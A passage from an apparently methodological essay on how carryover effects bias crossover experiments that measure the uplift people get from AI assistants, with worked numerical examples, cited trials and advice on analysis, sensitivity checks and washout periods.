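One field experiment gives some idea of how quickly such feelings might pass. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. during a one-day training event. Everyone had Microsoft's Copilot assistant for both tasks, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of taking an AI away. It does show how a frustrating first task can affect measurements in the second.

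In the first task, pairs of employees wrote a plan for using AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could work however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript, but many of them couldn't connect with their partners. The researchers then surveyed everyone's beliefs about AI, and the second group's beliefs were 0.34 standard deviations less positive.

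Everyone next worked alone on a second task. Before it, the group that had used the awkward procedure received training in treating AI as a "thought partner", while the other group had ordinary software training. By the end, the group with the thought-partner training had become more positive about AI and the other had changed less, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for where each group had started. They concluded that people had probably just recovered from the first task within the same day.

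The evidence for this recovery is indirect. Nobody measured beliefs before the first task, and one group attended in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The questionnaire also measured only beliefs, and the employees' work may not have recovered as quickly as their beliefs did. In the second task, 63% of the group that had worked freely submitted a document, compared with 45% of the group that had struggled with the procedure. The researchers suggest that fatigue or frustration may have carried over. If so, the second task's scores would miss some of the carryover, because the people it affected most had submitted nothing to score.

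## How does carryover bias the estimated uplift?

Carryover shifts the pooled estimate by half the difference between the two conditions' carryover effects. A crossover overestimates the uplift if an unaided session prepares people better for their next session than an AI-assisted one does, and underestimates it if the reverse is true.

Suppose the 40 novices get a harder specification, so that in a first session they average 40 marks unaided and 60 with the AI. The true uplift, τ, is then 20 marks. Let u be the average number of marks that an unaided first session adds to the next score, and a the average number that an AI-assisted first session adds. Either can be negative. The carryover gap, δ, is u − a.

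Liu and Zhang work with potential outcomes, the scores each person would get under each order, although researchers only ever see the scores for one of them. Because chance decides who gets which order, each group's average is an unbiased estimate of what everyone would have averaged in that order. The four averages are:

| Order | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 40 + τ | 40 + a |
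| Unaided first | 40 | 40 + τ + u |

The table leaves out period effects, which cancel. Subtracting the unaided average from the AI average gives:

- First session: (40 + τ) − 40 = τ
- Second session: (40 + τ + u) − (40 + a) = τ + u − a = τ + δ
- Pooled estimate, the average of the two: τ + δ/2

The uplift estimate from the first session is free of carryover bias because there was no earlier session to carry over from. All of the bias is in the second session's estimate, so averaging the two estimates cuts the bias in half.

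Only the difference between u and a matters, so carryover can be large without causing bias. If both kinds of first session added 30 marks, the pooled estimate would still be 20. The two need to be equal only on average, so some novices may learn more with the AI and others more without it, as long as these differences balance out. This requirement is weaker than the one for drug trials, where researchers want nothing to remain from the first treatment.

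The next table shows three possibilities when an unaided session adds 6 marks.

| What an AI session adds to the next score | δ | Second session with AI | Second session unaided | Second-session difference | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 marks | 0 | 66 | 46 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 marks | −4 | 66 | 50 | 16 | 18 |
| −6 marks | 12 | 66 | 34 | 32 | 26 |

In the middle row, the AI teaches well, so its former users do well without it and it looks less useful than it was. In the bottom row, people come to rely on the AI and do badly when they lose it, so it looks more useful than it was. A crossover therefore tends to underestimate the uplift from assistants that teach and overestimate the uplift from assistants that make people dependent.

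Carryover has to be very large to reverse the sign of the pooled estimate, because only half of the gap enters it. In this example, the AI would appear to make people perform worse only if δ were below −40, twice the size of the uplift.

A headache trial shows how much the second period can change the estimated effect. In a master's thesis, *Behavioral Carry-Over Effects and Power Considerations in Crossover Trials*, Shi (2023) reanalysed data from 253 patients who took acetaminophen with caffeine in one period and without it in the other. Caffeine added 0.6 points of pain relief in the first period (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 1.5) and 1.6 points in the second. The pooled estimate was 1.1 points (interval 0.6 to 1.7).

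The first period alone doesn't show whether caffeine helps. The pooled estimate seems to, but a true effect of 0.6 and a carryover gap of 1.0 would produce the same averages. Shi assumed there was no carryover because patients who had taken a placebo first had similar scores in the second period. That is reasonable but weak evidence, since each comparison group had only about 40 patients. The difference between the periods could also be due to chance.

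### Equal learning can still leave a gap

A gap can remain even if people learn the same amount with and without the AI, because unaided practice may help someone less if they then get the AI.

Suppose both kinds of first session teach the novices the same facts about networks. These facts raise a novice's score by 6 marks when working alone but by only 1 mark when working with the AI. In the second session, the unaided group averages 46 and the AI group averages 61, a difference of 15. Here δ is 1 − 6 = −5, so the pooled estimate is 17.5 instead of 20.

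This can even change the direction of the bias. Suppose the AI users learn only half as much, so their knowledge is worth 3 marks when they work alone. In the crossover, δ is then 1 − 3 = −2 and the pooled estimate is 19, slightly too low. An experiment that tested everyone unaided afterwards would find the AI users 3 marks behind, and its researchers might therefore expect a crossover to overestimate the uplift. With these numbers, it does so only if an AI session adds less than 1 mark to later unaided work.

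Unaided practice could also be more useful to people who then get the AI than to people who continue working alone. A novice who has struggled with a network for an afternoon may know what to ask and notice when the assistant is wrong. The gap would then be positive even if both groups had learned the same amount.

The crossover's own results can't distinguish these explanations. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, a review by Koner (2024), explains that the design produces four averages, which can reveal only three differences. Two of these reflect the effects of the treatment and the period. The third combines carryover with any change in the treatment's effect from one period to the next. If the AI adds 20 marks in the first session and 15 in the second, the people who used it first may have learned more, or the AI may be less useful to people with some experience. Researchers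 can test whether the differences in the two sessions are equal, but the test has serious problems.

### How much bias is worth accepting?

A biased estimate can still be the better one if it is much more precise. The usual way to compare them is the mean squared error, which is an estimate's variance plus the square of its bias. With N people, a standard deviation of σ in each session and a cross-period correlation of ρ, the errors are:

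- First session only: 4σ²/N
- Both sessions pooled: 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N + δ²/4

The pooled estimate has the smaller error when:

|δ| < σ√(8(1 + ρ)/N)

If ρ is 0.5, the limit is 0.55σ for a study of 40 people and 0.17σ for a study of 400. With a standard deviation of 20 marks, these limits are about 11 and 3.5 marks. A correlation of 0.25, closer to the values in software experiments, lowers the limits only slightly, to 0.50σ and 0.16σ.

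Existing experiments suggest that gaps often fall between the limits for small and large studies. The table of learning experiments in the previous section lists seven differences between AI and control groups. If each were the carryover gap in a crossover with a correlation of 0.5, pooling would be better for six in a study of 40 people, but for only one, the tutoring version of GPT-4, in a study of 400.

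The next table applies this to the invented marks, again with a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.5. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| δ | People | Typical error, first session only | Typical error, pooled | Pooled 95% intervals that contain the true uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 40 | 6.3 marks | 3.7 marks | 90% |
| −4 | 400 | 2.0 marks | 2.2 marks | 48% |
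| 12 | 40 | 6.3 marks | 6.8 marks | 52% |
| 12 | 400 | 2.0 marks | 6.1 marks | Almost none |

Recruiting more people reduces random error but leaves the bias unchanged. In a small study, carryover has to be larger before the first session alone gives a better estimate than pooling both sessions, because the first-session estimate is so imprecise. With 40 people and δ at −4, the pooled estimate is 2 marks too low on average, but the first-session estimate would typically be off by more than 6.

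The pooled estimate's confidence interval accounts only for random error. As the study grows, the interval narrows around τ + δ/2 and may exclude τ. When the gap is exactly at the limit, the two estimates have the same mean squared error, but with a correlation of 0.5 the pooled 95% interval contains the true uplift only 59% of the time, regardless of study size. A small study can therefore reasonably use the pooled estimate as its best guess and still report an interval that is too narrow.

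In large studies, carryover can make almost all the intervals miss the true effect. Liu and Zhang simulated studies with 800 people, a true effect of 0.50 and a carryover gap of 0.30. The pooled estimate was off by 0.15, as the formula predicts, and only about 2% of its 95% intervals contained the true effect.

Researchers can include the second session but give it less weight than the first. With 400 people and δ at −4, giving the second session a quarter of the weight produces an average estimate of 19 and a typical error of 1.7 marks, which is lower than the error of either estimate in the table. But choosing the best weight requires a rough idea of the gap, which researchers usually lack.

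Companies face a similar choice in switchback experiments, which repeatedly turn a feature on and off. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) finds that when carryover lasts longer, switching less often reduces the mean squared error. When the immediate effect is large relative to carryover, switching more often is better.

### How large are gaps in practice?

No one seems to have estimated typical gaps for crossovers that test AI assistance, but political scientists have some figures for survey experiments. Liu and Zhang calculated the gap in eight papers with statistically significant pooled estimates. The absolute gap averaged 35% of the pooled effect, which would mean a bias of about 18%. This probably overstates the true gaps, because random error can produce a nonzero estimate even when the true gap is zero, and one of the papers had only 24 participants in each comparison.

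Better evidence comes from *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2026), which ran six classic political science experiments with 13,163 American adults, randomly assigning them to be measured once or repeatedly. Effects were consistently smaller with repeated measurement, by roughly 20% according to Liu and Zhang's summary. If unequal carryover caused a loss of that size in a crossover, the difference between the two carryover effects would be about 40% of the treatment effect.

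Repeated measurement also includes surveys that question people before and after a single treatment, so carryover between treatments may not explain all of the loss. People may want their answers to look consistent. That desire presumably matters less, and learning more, when the outcome is a working network. The survey results show that a bias of this size can occur, but they are a poor guide to its size or direction in AI experiments.

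### False positives and missed effects

In *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, Shi and Ye (2024) compare having the treatment first with not having it first. They add the effect of this difference on a later untreated session to its effect on a later treated one. If the sum is positive, the pooled estimate is too low, and if it is negative, the estimate is too high.

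In an AI experiment, the sum is positive if people who start with the AI tend to do better later, whichever condition they are in. A one-sided test for whether the AI raises scores then produces no more false positives than it should, but it becomes more likely to miss a real uplift. If people who start with the AI tend to do worse later, the test produces too many false positives.

Suppose an assistant gives no uplift, but δ is 4 because a session with it leaves people less prepared than an unaided session would. A test that should give a false positive 2.5% of the time then gives one about 9% of the time with 40 people and 52% with 400. These figures again assume a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.5. A larger study makes the mistake more likely because it reduces the random error but not the bias.

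According to Koner, Willan and Pater suggested in 1986 that a treatment with no effect would usually have no carryover either, at least when compared with a placebo or a standard treatment. They thought physical carryover could be an exception, but psychological carryover could not.

Learning doesn't fit this argument well. An assistant might do a task about as well as novices would have done it themselves, giving no uplift while depriving them of practice. This may have happened in Shen and Tamkin's study, where programmers with AI were not significantly faster but scored much lower on the quiz afterwards.

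Shi and Ye give a medical example that resembles losing an AI assistant. In an HIV-prevention trial, 247 adolescent girls and young women used a vaginal ring for six months and a daily pill for another six, in random order. Someone used to replacing the ring only once a month might find daily pills a burden and skip them, which would make the ring look better than it is. A gap between treatments wouldn't break the habit, and it would have been unethical to leave the participants unprotected.

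Proper use was 7.6 percentage points more common with the ring than with the pills in the first period, and 8.4 points more common in the second. Any effect of switching was therefore probably small, but the trial provides only weak evidence for this because the first-period difference alone had a standard error of 6.4 points.

When carryover hides part of a real effect, pooling the sessions can still give more power than using the first session alone. Shi and Ye calculated that it does if the bias removes less than 41% of the effect at a correlation of 0.3, 50% at 0.5, or 61% at 0.7. They also simulated a future trial in which a simpler pill regime might build good habits that last into the second period. They set the true effect at 10 percentage points and included enough participants to give the pooled test about 80% power.

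| Share of the effect that carryover hides | Participants | Power, first session only | Power, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 325 | 44% | 80% |
| 25% | 680 | 68% | 80% |
| 45% | 1,900 | 88% | 79% |

When carryover hides a quarter of the effect, the trial needs twice as many people, but pooling the two sessions is still useful. When carryover hides 45%, the trial needs almost six times as many, and the researchers would do better to ignore the second session.

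Unlike the limit for mean squared error, these limits don't depend on the number of participants, because detecting an uplift is easier than measuring it. With 400 novices and δ at −12, the pooled estimate averages 14 marks instead of 20. It is still more likely than the first session alone to show that the AI helps, but its typical error is about 6 marks, compared with 2 for the first session alone. Uplift studies are usually meant to measure how much the AI helps, so the limit for mean squared error is more relevant.

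### Which uplift does the study want?

So far the true uplift has meant the uplift in a first session. But an AI's value may change as people gain experience, and it may depend on how they gained it. Jiang and Ding (2026), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, therefore define a separate effect for each treatment history. With two sessions, there are three:

- the effect of the AI in the first session
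- its effect in the second session on people who worked unaided in the first
- its effect in the second session on people who had the AI in the first

The difference is clearest when people come to rely on the AI. In the earlier case, an AI session lowers the next unaided score by 6 marks. Suppose that people who get the AI again average 66, the same as people who first get it in their second session.

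| First session | Second session with AI | Second session unaided | Effect of the AI in the second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 66 | 46 | 20 |
| AI | 66 | 34 | 32 |

A two-order crossover provides only the 66 in the top row and the 34 in the bottom row, because nobody does both sessions in the same condition. It therefore can't estimate either second-session effect without further assumptions. Jiang and Ding prove that it can estimate only the first-session effect without bias. If researchers also include people who have the AI twice and people who work unaided twice, they can estimate all three effects, but they must divide the participants among four groups.

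Which effect is relevant depends on the practical question. For a study of what an AI system adds for people new to a task, it is the effect in the first session. If the system is going to people who have already practised by other means, it is the effect after an unaided session. A company thinking of cancelling its subscription needs to know how its employees would do without a tool they are used to, which is the 32 in the bottom row.

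A fourth comparison, between steady access and no access, may be closest to how people use AI over a longer project. Here the difference is 66 − 46 = 20. Shi and Ye use this comparison for the second session and aim to estimate the average of it and the first-session effect. That average can differ from the first-session effect, so their rule about underestimation doesn't always match the sign of δ.

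In the example of equal learning, the novices' second scores were the same however they had spent the first session, so there was no carryover under Shi and Ye's definition. The AI raised scores by 20 marks in the first session and 15 in the second, and 17.5 is the correct average. But a study of first-time users needs the first-session figure of 20, so for that purpose 17.5 is 2.5 marks too low. Researchers need to decide which figure they want before they can say whether the estimate is biased.

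Most uplift studies measure how much an AI helps people who haven't done the task before, so the first session is usually the right standard. But a single afternoon may not show how much an AI helps someone who uses it for weeks and gets better at both the task and the tool. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who keep the AI throughout with people who never have it.

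## Can a study test for carryover and then decide how to analyse its data?

Researchers can test for carryover, but they shouldn't use the result to choose their estimate. The test misses most differences in carryover of a realistic size, and choosing an estimate this way makes the confidence interval too narrow even when the difference is zero.

The statistician James Grizzle proposed the procedure in 1965. Researchers first test whether the carryover gap, δ, is zero. If they find a significant gap, they discard the second session and report the first-period estimate; otherwise, they report the pooled estimate. Either way, they give the usual 95% confidence interval, as if they had picked that estimate before seeing the data.

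To test for carryover, researchers add each person's two marks and compare the average totals in the two orders. Everyone has one session with the AI and one without, so the uplift and ordinary practice raise both totals equally. The average total for people who started unaided, minus the average for people who started with the AI, therefore estimates δ.

The table uses the harder network task, where the true uplift is 20 marks. In every row, an unaided first session adds 6 marks to the next score. A first session with AI also adds 6 marks in the top two rows, but subtracts 6 in the bottom two.

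| Gap (δ) | Order | First mark | Second mark | Total | AI mark minus unaided mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI first | 60 | 46 | 106 | 14 |
| 0 | Unaided first | 40 | 66 | 106 | 26 |
| 12 | AI first | 60 | 34 | 94 | 26 |
| 12 | Unaided first | 40 | 66 | 106 | 26 |

The AI's advantage over unaided work is the wrong column to compare between the orders, because that comparison tests mainly for practice. Practice raises everyone's second mark, so the advantage differs between the orders even when there is no gap. With a gap of 12, the advantage happens to be the same in both. *SmartWalkCoach* (2026), a study of an AI walking companion, relies on this comparison (the interaction between treatment and order) and takes a non-significant result as a sign that there was no carryover.

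### Other causes of a gap

Even the right comparison can't show that carryover caused the gap. The AI may be more useful in one session than in the other, as the previous section explained, or the two groups may differ in ability. If the people who started unaided happened to be 6 marks better in each session, their total would be 12 marks higher without any carryover. Random assignment makes such differences average out over many experiments, but not within a single small one.

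All three explanations are possible for the results of the trial in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen people assigned diagnostic codes to Swedish hospital notes, with and without an AI tool that suggested codes. Everyone coded ten long notes, then ten short ones. On the long notes, the tool cut the median time by 123 seconds, or 46%. On the short notes, people with the tool were 11 seconds slower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

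The researchers concluded that the tool helps more with long notes, which is plausible because short notes leave less time to save. But the people who coded the short notes without the tool had just used it on the long ones, and may have learned from its suggestions. Nationality could also have affected the result, since five of the six people who started with the tool were Swedish, compared with three of the nine who started without it. If Swedes read Swedish notes faster, the tool would appear more helpful in the first session, when the mostly Swedish group used it, than in the second, when the other group did.

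Chomutare and colleagues analysed the sessions separately, partly to avoid the complications of carryover. This keeps carryover out of the first session's estimate, but the second session's estimate still includes the full difference in carryover between the groups.

Researchers can easily read too much into such results. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, for example, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 students to find vague or contradictory wording in software requirements, once with ChatGPT and once without, a week apart. ChatGPT made them less accurate. Students who started without it improved by about 12% between sessions, while those who started with it improved by about 7%. The team called this "a clear indication of a carryover effect" and suggested that starting with ChatGPT may slow learning.

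But one group gained ChatGPT between the sessions and the other lost it, so their improvements would differ even without carryover. In the top half of the table, people who start unaided improve by 26 marks and people who start with the AI drop by 14. Broccia and colleagues used a statistical model to hold ChatGPT use constant, but a student's order and session together determine whether ChatGPT was available, so separating the two effects depends largely on the model's assumptions. Everyone also inspected the requirements for one video game first and another second, and ChatGPT may have been less of a hindrance with the second. Slower learning would fit Shen and Tamkin's results with programmers, but this experiment adds little evidence for it.

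### How large a gap can the test detect?

Subtracting one mark from the other cancels stable differences between people, whereas adding them doubles those differences. With N people split equally between the orders, the estimated gap has this variance:

Variance of the estimated gap = 8σ²(1 + ρ)/N

The variance of the carryover estimate is 2(1 + ρ) times that of the first-period estimate, where ρ is the correlation between sessions. A high correlation makes the pooled estimate more precise but the carryover test less precise.

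If marks have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.5 between sessions, a study of 40 novices has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 9 marks by pooling both sessions, or 18 marks from the first session alone. A carryover gap would have to be 31 marks to have the same chance of being detected, and about 10 marks even in a study of 400 people.

When the gap exceeds the limit given in the previous section, analysing the first session alone has a smaller typical error than pooling the sessions. That limit equals one standard error of the estimated gap, and a test at the usual 5% level detects a gap of that size only about 17% of the time. Recruiting more people doesn't raise that rate, because the limit shrinks along with the standard error.

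Liu and Zhang compare the two tests using the welfare survey experiment described earlier. With 80% power, a test using only the first answers could detect a treatment effect as small as 0.20 points on the three-point scale, while the smallest gap the carryover test could detect was 0.34 points. They also created an artificial gap by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone in one order, and the carryover test result was still not significant.

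More generally, they prove that the carryover test has less power than the test of the treatment effect that uses only the first session, if people's two results are not negatively correlated and the gap is no larger than the treatment effect. A study large enough to detect such a gap reliably could therefore have detected the treatment effect from that session alone. Byron Brown made a similar point in 1980 with an example in which detecting a troublesome amount of carryover required ten times as many patients as detecting the treatment effect in a parallel-group trial.

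The condition on the gap's size may not hold for AI assistance, because an assistant that gives little or no uplift can still leave a gap. The carryover test might then be the more powerful of the two, but it would still need a large study to detect gaps like those in the learning experiments. With a correlation of 0.25, detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 2,000 people.

### What software engineers do about carryover

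Crossovers in software engineering are far smaller than that. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, reviewed 67 experiments in papers published between 2015 and March 2024 and found a median of 21 participants. With 21 participants and a correlation of 0.25, a gap must be about two standard deviations for the carryover test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The largest difference in the earlier table of learning experiments was 0.74.

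| How the researchers handled carryover | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Included it in the main statistical model | 2 |
| Tested for it separately | 6 |
| Mentioned it as an unaddressed limitation | 17 |
| Did not mention it, or assumed the design made it negligible | 42 |

Only three of the experiments had a washout, and the reported lengths were between 30 minutes and a day. Usual practice is probably worse, because every paper in the review cited a set of guidelines on analysing crossovers. An earlier review of 38 studies found none that dealt with carryover in the analysis.

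Frattini and colleagues want more researchers to include carryover in their models, but in a two-order crossover this usually means adding a term for the order each person followed. *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (2025) includes such a term and acknowledges that it cannot separate carryover from changes in the treatment effect between periods. Adding the term also doesn't change the pooled estimate when everyone completes both sessions, so any bias remains. It is therefore less worrying that only two experiments modelled carryover than that so many were reported without any reason to think the gap was small.

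### A recent AI study that found no order effect

In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* (Roark, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 44 medical students prepared for two case discussions about 13 days apart, using a custom version of ChatGPT for one and ordinary resources for the other. Teachers who didn't know which students had used the AI marked the preparation forms out of 12. The average was 10.3 with the AI and 9.4 without it.

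The researchers reported no significant "sequence effects" on these marks (P = 0.09), but their test compared the AI's advantage in the two orders, as in the last column of the first table. That test would mostly detect a difference in difficulty or marking between the cases. The result was significant for the discussions themselves (P = 0.007), which may only mean that students found one case easier to discuss.

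A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives the estimated gap a standard error of about 0.8 points. The correct test would therefore have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.2 points, which is more than twice the AI's estimated benefit of 0.9 points. A gap of 1.8 points would be enough to produce the whole estimated benefit even if the AI had no true effect, and the test would miss a gap of that size almost 40% of the time.

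A gap that large seems unlikely here. Studying Cushing disease with a chatbot probably does little to prepare a student for a prostate cancer case, although students could have learned how to fill in the form. The result is credible mainly because the two cases cover different material, and a non-significant test adds almost no further support.

### Freeman's objection

A very large study could overcome the problem of low power, but in 1989 Peter Freeman showed that the two-step procedure also goes wrong when there is no gap to detect. Liu and Zhang report that he found its 95% confidence intervals contain the true effect less than 95% of the time when there is no gap, and much less often when there is one. He concluded that the procedure was too misleading for practical use.

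Many statisticians agreed, but others kept using it. Senn, in *Viewpoint*, complained that he still came across it more than 30 years later. The protocol for a software study, *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025), includes a carryover test "to ensure validity" but doesn't say what the researchers will do if they find carryover.

Freeman assumed normally distributed results, equal variances and equal groups. Liu and Zhang drop these assumptions and reach much the same conclusion. In their version of the welfare experiment, the procedure's 95% intervals contain the true effect 92.4% of the time when the gap is zero, but only 43.3% of the time when it is 0.19 points.

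The more obvious of the two causes is that the test often misses a real difference, so researchers report a biased pooled estimate with a narrow interval around it.

The other cause is selection, which operates even when δ is zero. The estimated gap is the second session's uplift estimate minus the first's. If there is no true gap, the test gives a false alarm when these two estimates are far apart, often because chance has pushed the first one well away from the truth. Researchers following the procedure then report that first estimate. With a correlation of 0.5 and equally variable sessions, the first-period interval contains the true uplift 95% of the time overall, but only about 47% of the time after a false alarm. False alarms happen in 5% of studies, which lowers the procedure's overall coverage to about 93%.

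Liu and Zhang show that if the gap is zero, this loss of coverage occurs exactly when pooling is more precise than using the first session alone. That is also the only situation in which precision is a reason to run a crossover.

The next table applies the procedure to the novices, again with a standard deviation of 20 marks and a correlation of 0.5.

| δ | People | Chance that the test detects the gap | Two-step 95% intervals that contain the true uplift |
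|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 40 | 7% | 88% |
| 12 | 40 | 20% | 59% |
| −4 | 400 | 21% | 57% |
| 12 | 400 | 93% | 90% |

For a gap of −4, the larger study does worse because its pooled interval is narrower but the test still usually misses the gap. Liu and Zhang found the same pattern in simulations based on a large political science experiment with a gap of −0.119 points. As they added participants, coverage fell to about 37% and then recovered. With 2,879 people, the test detected the gap more than 99% of the time, so the procedure almost always discarded the second session. This made the procedure reliable but lost the precision that the second session was meant to provide.

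### Reporting both sessions without choosing between them

Researchers can instead estimate the uplift in each session with one regression:

mark = b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × second session + b₃ × AI × second session + error

"AI" is 1 when the person has the AI and 0 otherwise, and "second session" is 1 in the second session and 0 in the first. The first-session uplift is b₁ and the second-session uplift is b₁ + b₃, so b₃ estimates the gap between them. The pooled estimate is b₁ + b₃/2. Each person contributes two related marks, so the standard errors have to be clustered by person to avoid treating the marks as if they came from separate people.

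Averaging everyone's AI mark minus their unaided mark gives the same pooled estimate as the regression only when the groups are the same size, because otherwise practice doesn't cancel. Suppose 40 people start with the AI and 20 start unaided, with no carryover gap. In the first table, their average differences are 14 and 26 marks. The average over all 60 people is 18, but the regression gives the two orders equal weight and produces the correct estimate of 20.

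The regression does not remove carryover bias. Researchers can report b₃ with its confidence interval, which shows how little they can learn about the gap from the study, but they still need a reason from outside the study to think the gap is small. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, an article on repeated experiments with one person, likewise says that any assumption of no carryover needs theoretical or empirical support. For AI assistance, the best support would be a learning experiment like those described earlier, using similar work.

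Studies with many periods can try to estimate carryover separately. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* is the protocol for a trial in which hospitals switch a fracture-detection tool on and off over a series of monthly periods. The researchers worry that clinicians may keep reading scans differently after the tool is off, so their main model includes a term for carryover that changes over time. This can work if the model correctly describes how carryover builds up and fades.

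### How large would the gap have to be?

In a two-session study, Liu and Zhang recommend a sensitivity analysis, which asks how large a gap would change the conclusion. Researchers subtract δ/2 from the pooled estimate for any gap they consider plausible, and the standard error stays the same. If t is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error, a significant result stops being significant at the 5% level when the gap reaches:

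δ = 2(1 − 1.96/|t|) × pooled estimate

A positive estimate remains significant for any gap up to twice the lower limit of its confidence interval. Suppose a study finds an uplift of 18 marks with a standard error of 6. Then t is 3, the interval runs from 6.2 to 29.8, and the result remains significant for any gap up to about 12.5 marks. Of the seven differences in the earlier table of learning experiments, only Shen and Tamkin's, at about 15 marks, is larger, so the AI probably does help in this case.

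Liu and Zhang analysed eight political science papers. On average, the gap would have had to be 1.17 times the pooled effect to remove significance, and the estimated gap was 0.35 times the effect. The direction of most of these results therefore looks safe. But in the paper with only 24 participants per comparison, a gap of 0.43 times the effect would have been enough to remove significance.

This analysis protects a claim that the AI helps, but not a claim about how much it helps. To support the second claim, researchers can report the corrected estimate over a range of gaps. If they consider gaps from −8 to 8 marks plausible, the estimate of 18 ranges from 14 to 22, and the confidence intervals together run from about 2 to 34. They should set the range of gaps before they see the results, or they may be tempted to choose one that preserves their conclusion.

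Liu and Zhang also suggest reporting the pooled estimate when it is robust to plausible gaps and the first-period estimate otherwise. This partly conflicts with their criticism of the two-step procedure, because an estimate's robustness depends partly on how large it happened to be. It would be safer to name one of the two estimates as the main one in advance and report both.

### Results that suggest the AI is safe

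Liu and Zhang apply their analysis only to significant results, reasoning that researchers don't otherwise need to defend a pooled estimate. But researchers studying a dangerous task may use a small, non-significant uplift to argue that an AI system is safe. They need to defend that conclusion too, and the concern in this case is a negative gap, which makes the pooled uplift too small.

Suppose a developer considers an uplift of 15 marks dangerous, and a crossover gives an estimate of 4 with a standard error of 3. The upper limit of the confidence interval is 9.9, which seems to rule out a dangerous uplift. Correcting for a gap of δ changes the upper limit to 9.9 − δ/2. It reaches 15 when:

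δ = 2 × (9.9 − 15) ≈ −10 marks

That is half a standard deviation. The largest advantage in the earlier table for people who had studied with AI was about 6 marks, in Contractor and Reyes's first test. Better learning alone would therefore probably not produce such a gap in one session. But unaided practice may also improve scores less for people who then get the AI. If it adds only 1 mark to their next score, while an AI session adds 12 marks to later unaided work, the gap is −11. The corrected upper limit is then 15.4, and the study can no longer rule out a dangerous uplift.

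## Does a gap between sessions wash out knowledge?

After a gap of several weeks, people have probably forgotten most of the particular cases they saw and some of the facts they learned, but if they learned a better way of working, they may keep nearly all of it. During a long gap, some participants also drop out, and the others have time to learn elsewhere.

In a drug trial, the drug's half-life determines how long the washout should be, because the body clears a roughly constant share of what remains each day. Memory fades less evenly. *Memory Effects and Experimental Design* (Haygood and Evans, 2018), a book chapter on experiments in which people judge images, reports that most forgetting happens within the first month, after which it levels off. The chapter attributes forgetting mainly to interference and competition from other memories, so what people do during a washout may matter as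 well as its length.

Knowledge that people can't recall may still help them. Haygood and Evans describe experiments in which people handled material more easily the second time even though they couldn't recall or recognise it. Psychologists call this implicit memory, and it is clearest in skills such as riding a bike. A novice who has forgotten the command for finding network faults may still pick it out of a manual faster than someone who never used it.

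Learning may be more like exercise than like a drug. According to *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, a single workout makes muscles respond better to insulin for a day or two, while repeated workouts may cause longer-lasting changes. A few days of rest would wash out the first effect but not the second.

### How much carryover would remain?

Suppose the carryover gap is 0.4 standard deviations right after the first session, close to the difference in Liu and colleagues' reading experiment. That is 8 marks on the novices' scale, which would bias the pooled estimate by 4 marks. How much a washout would help depends on how fast the gap shrinks.

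Contractor and Reyes's experiment gives a rough starting point because it tested the same students twice. The AI group's advantage was 0.28 standard deviations straight after studying and 0.21 a week later, so about three quarters remained. The table shows three ways the carryover gap could change after the first week, assuming that it also falls by a quarter during that week.

| How the carryover gap fades | 1 week | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
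|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate, like a drug | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| More and more slowly | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Half fades quickly and half never fades | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the top row, the gap loses a quarter of its remaining size every week, so its half-life is about 2.4 weeks. Under the clinical rule of five half-lives, the washout would be 12 weeks. In the middle row, the share left after t weeks is (1 + t)^−0.415. In the bottom row, half of the gap comes from facts that people forget with a half-life of one week, and the other half comes from a better method that they keep.

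All three rows agree after a week, so a one-week follow-up can't show which is right. After 12 weeks, the bias in the pooled estimate would be about 0.1 marks in the top row, 1.4 in the middle row and 2 in the bottom row.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the study. At a correlation of 0.5, pooling was worthwhile up to a carryover gap of 0.55 standard deviations with 40 people and 0.17 with 400. The small study could pool its sessions without any washout. The large one would need a washout of about three weeks if the gap fades at a constant rate, and about six and a half weeks if it fades more and more slowly. If half of the gap never fades, no washout would be long enough for the large study.

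The one-week figure is uncertain because the two tests had different questions and roughly a fifth of the advantage on the first test came from rule-breaking. Without that fifth, the advantage would have been about 0.22 standard deviations, and hardly any of it would have faded by the second test. In Barcaui's experiment, the chatbot users were still behind after 45 days, so a six-week washout would not have removed the difference.

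A washout could create a carryover gap. Suppose an aided and an unaided session each add 10 marks to the score in a session that follows immediately. If people remember what they worked out themselves better than what an assistant told them, the unaided group might keep 8 of those marks after a month and the aided group only 5. The carryover gap would grow from 0 to 3 marks.

### What radiologists remember

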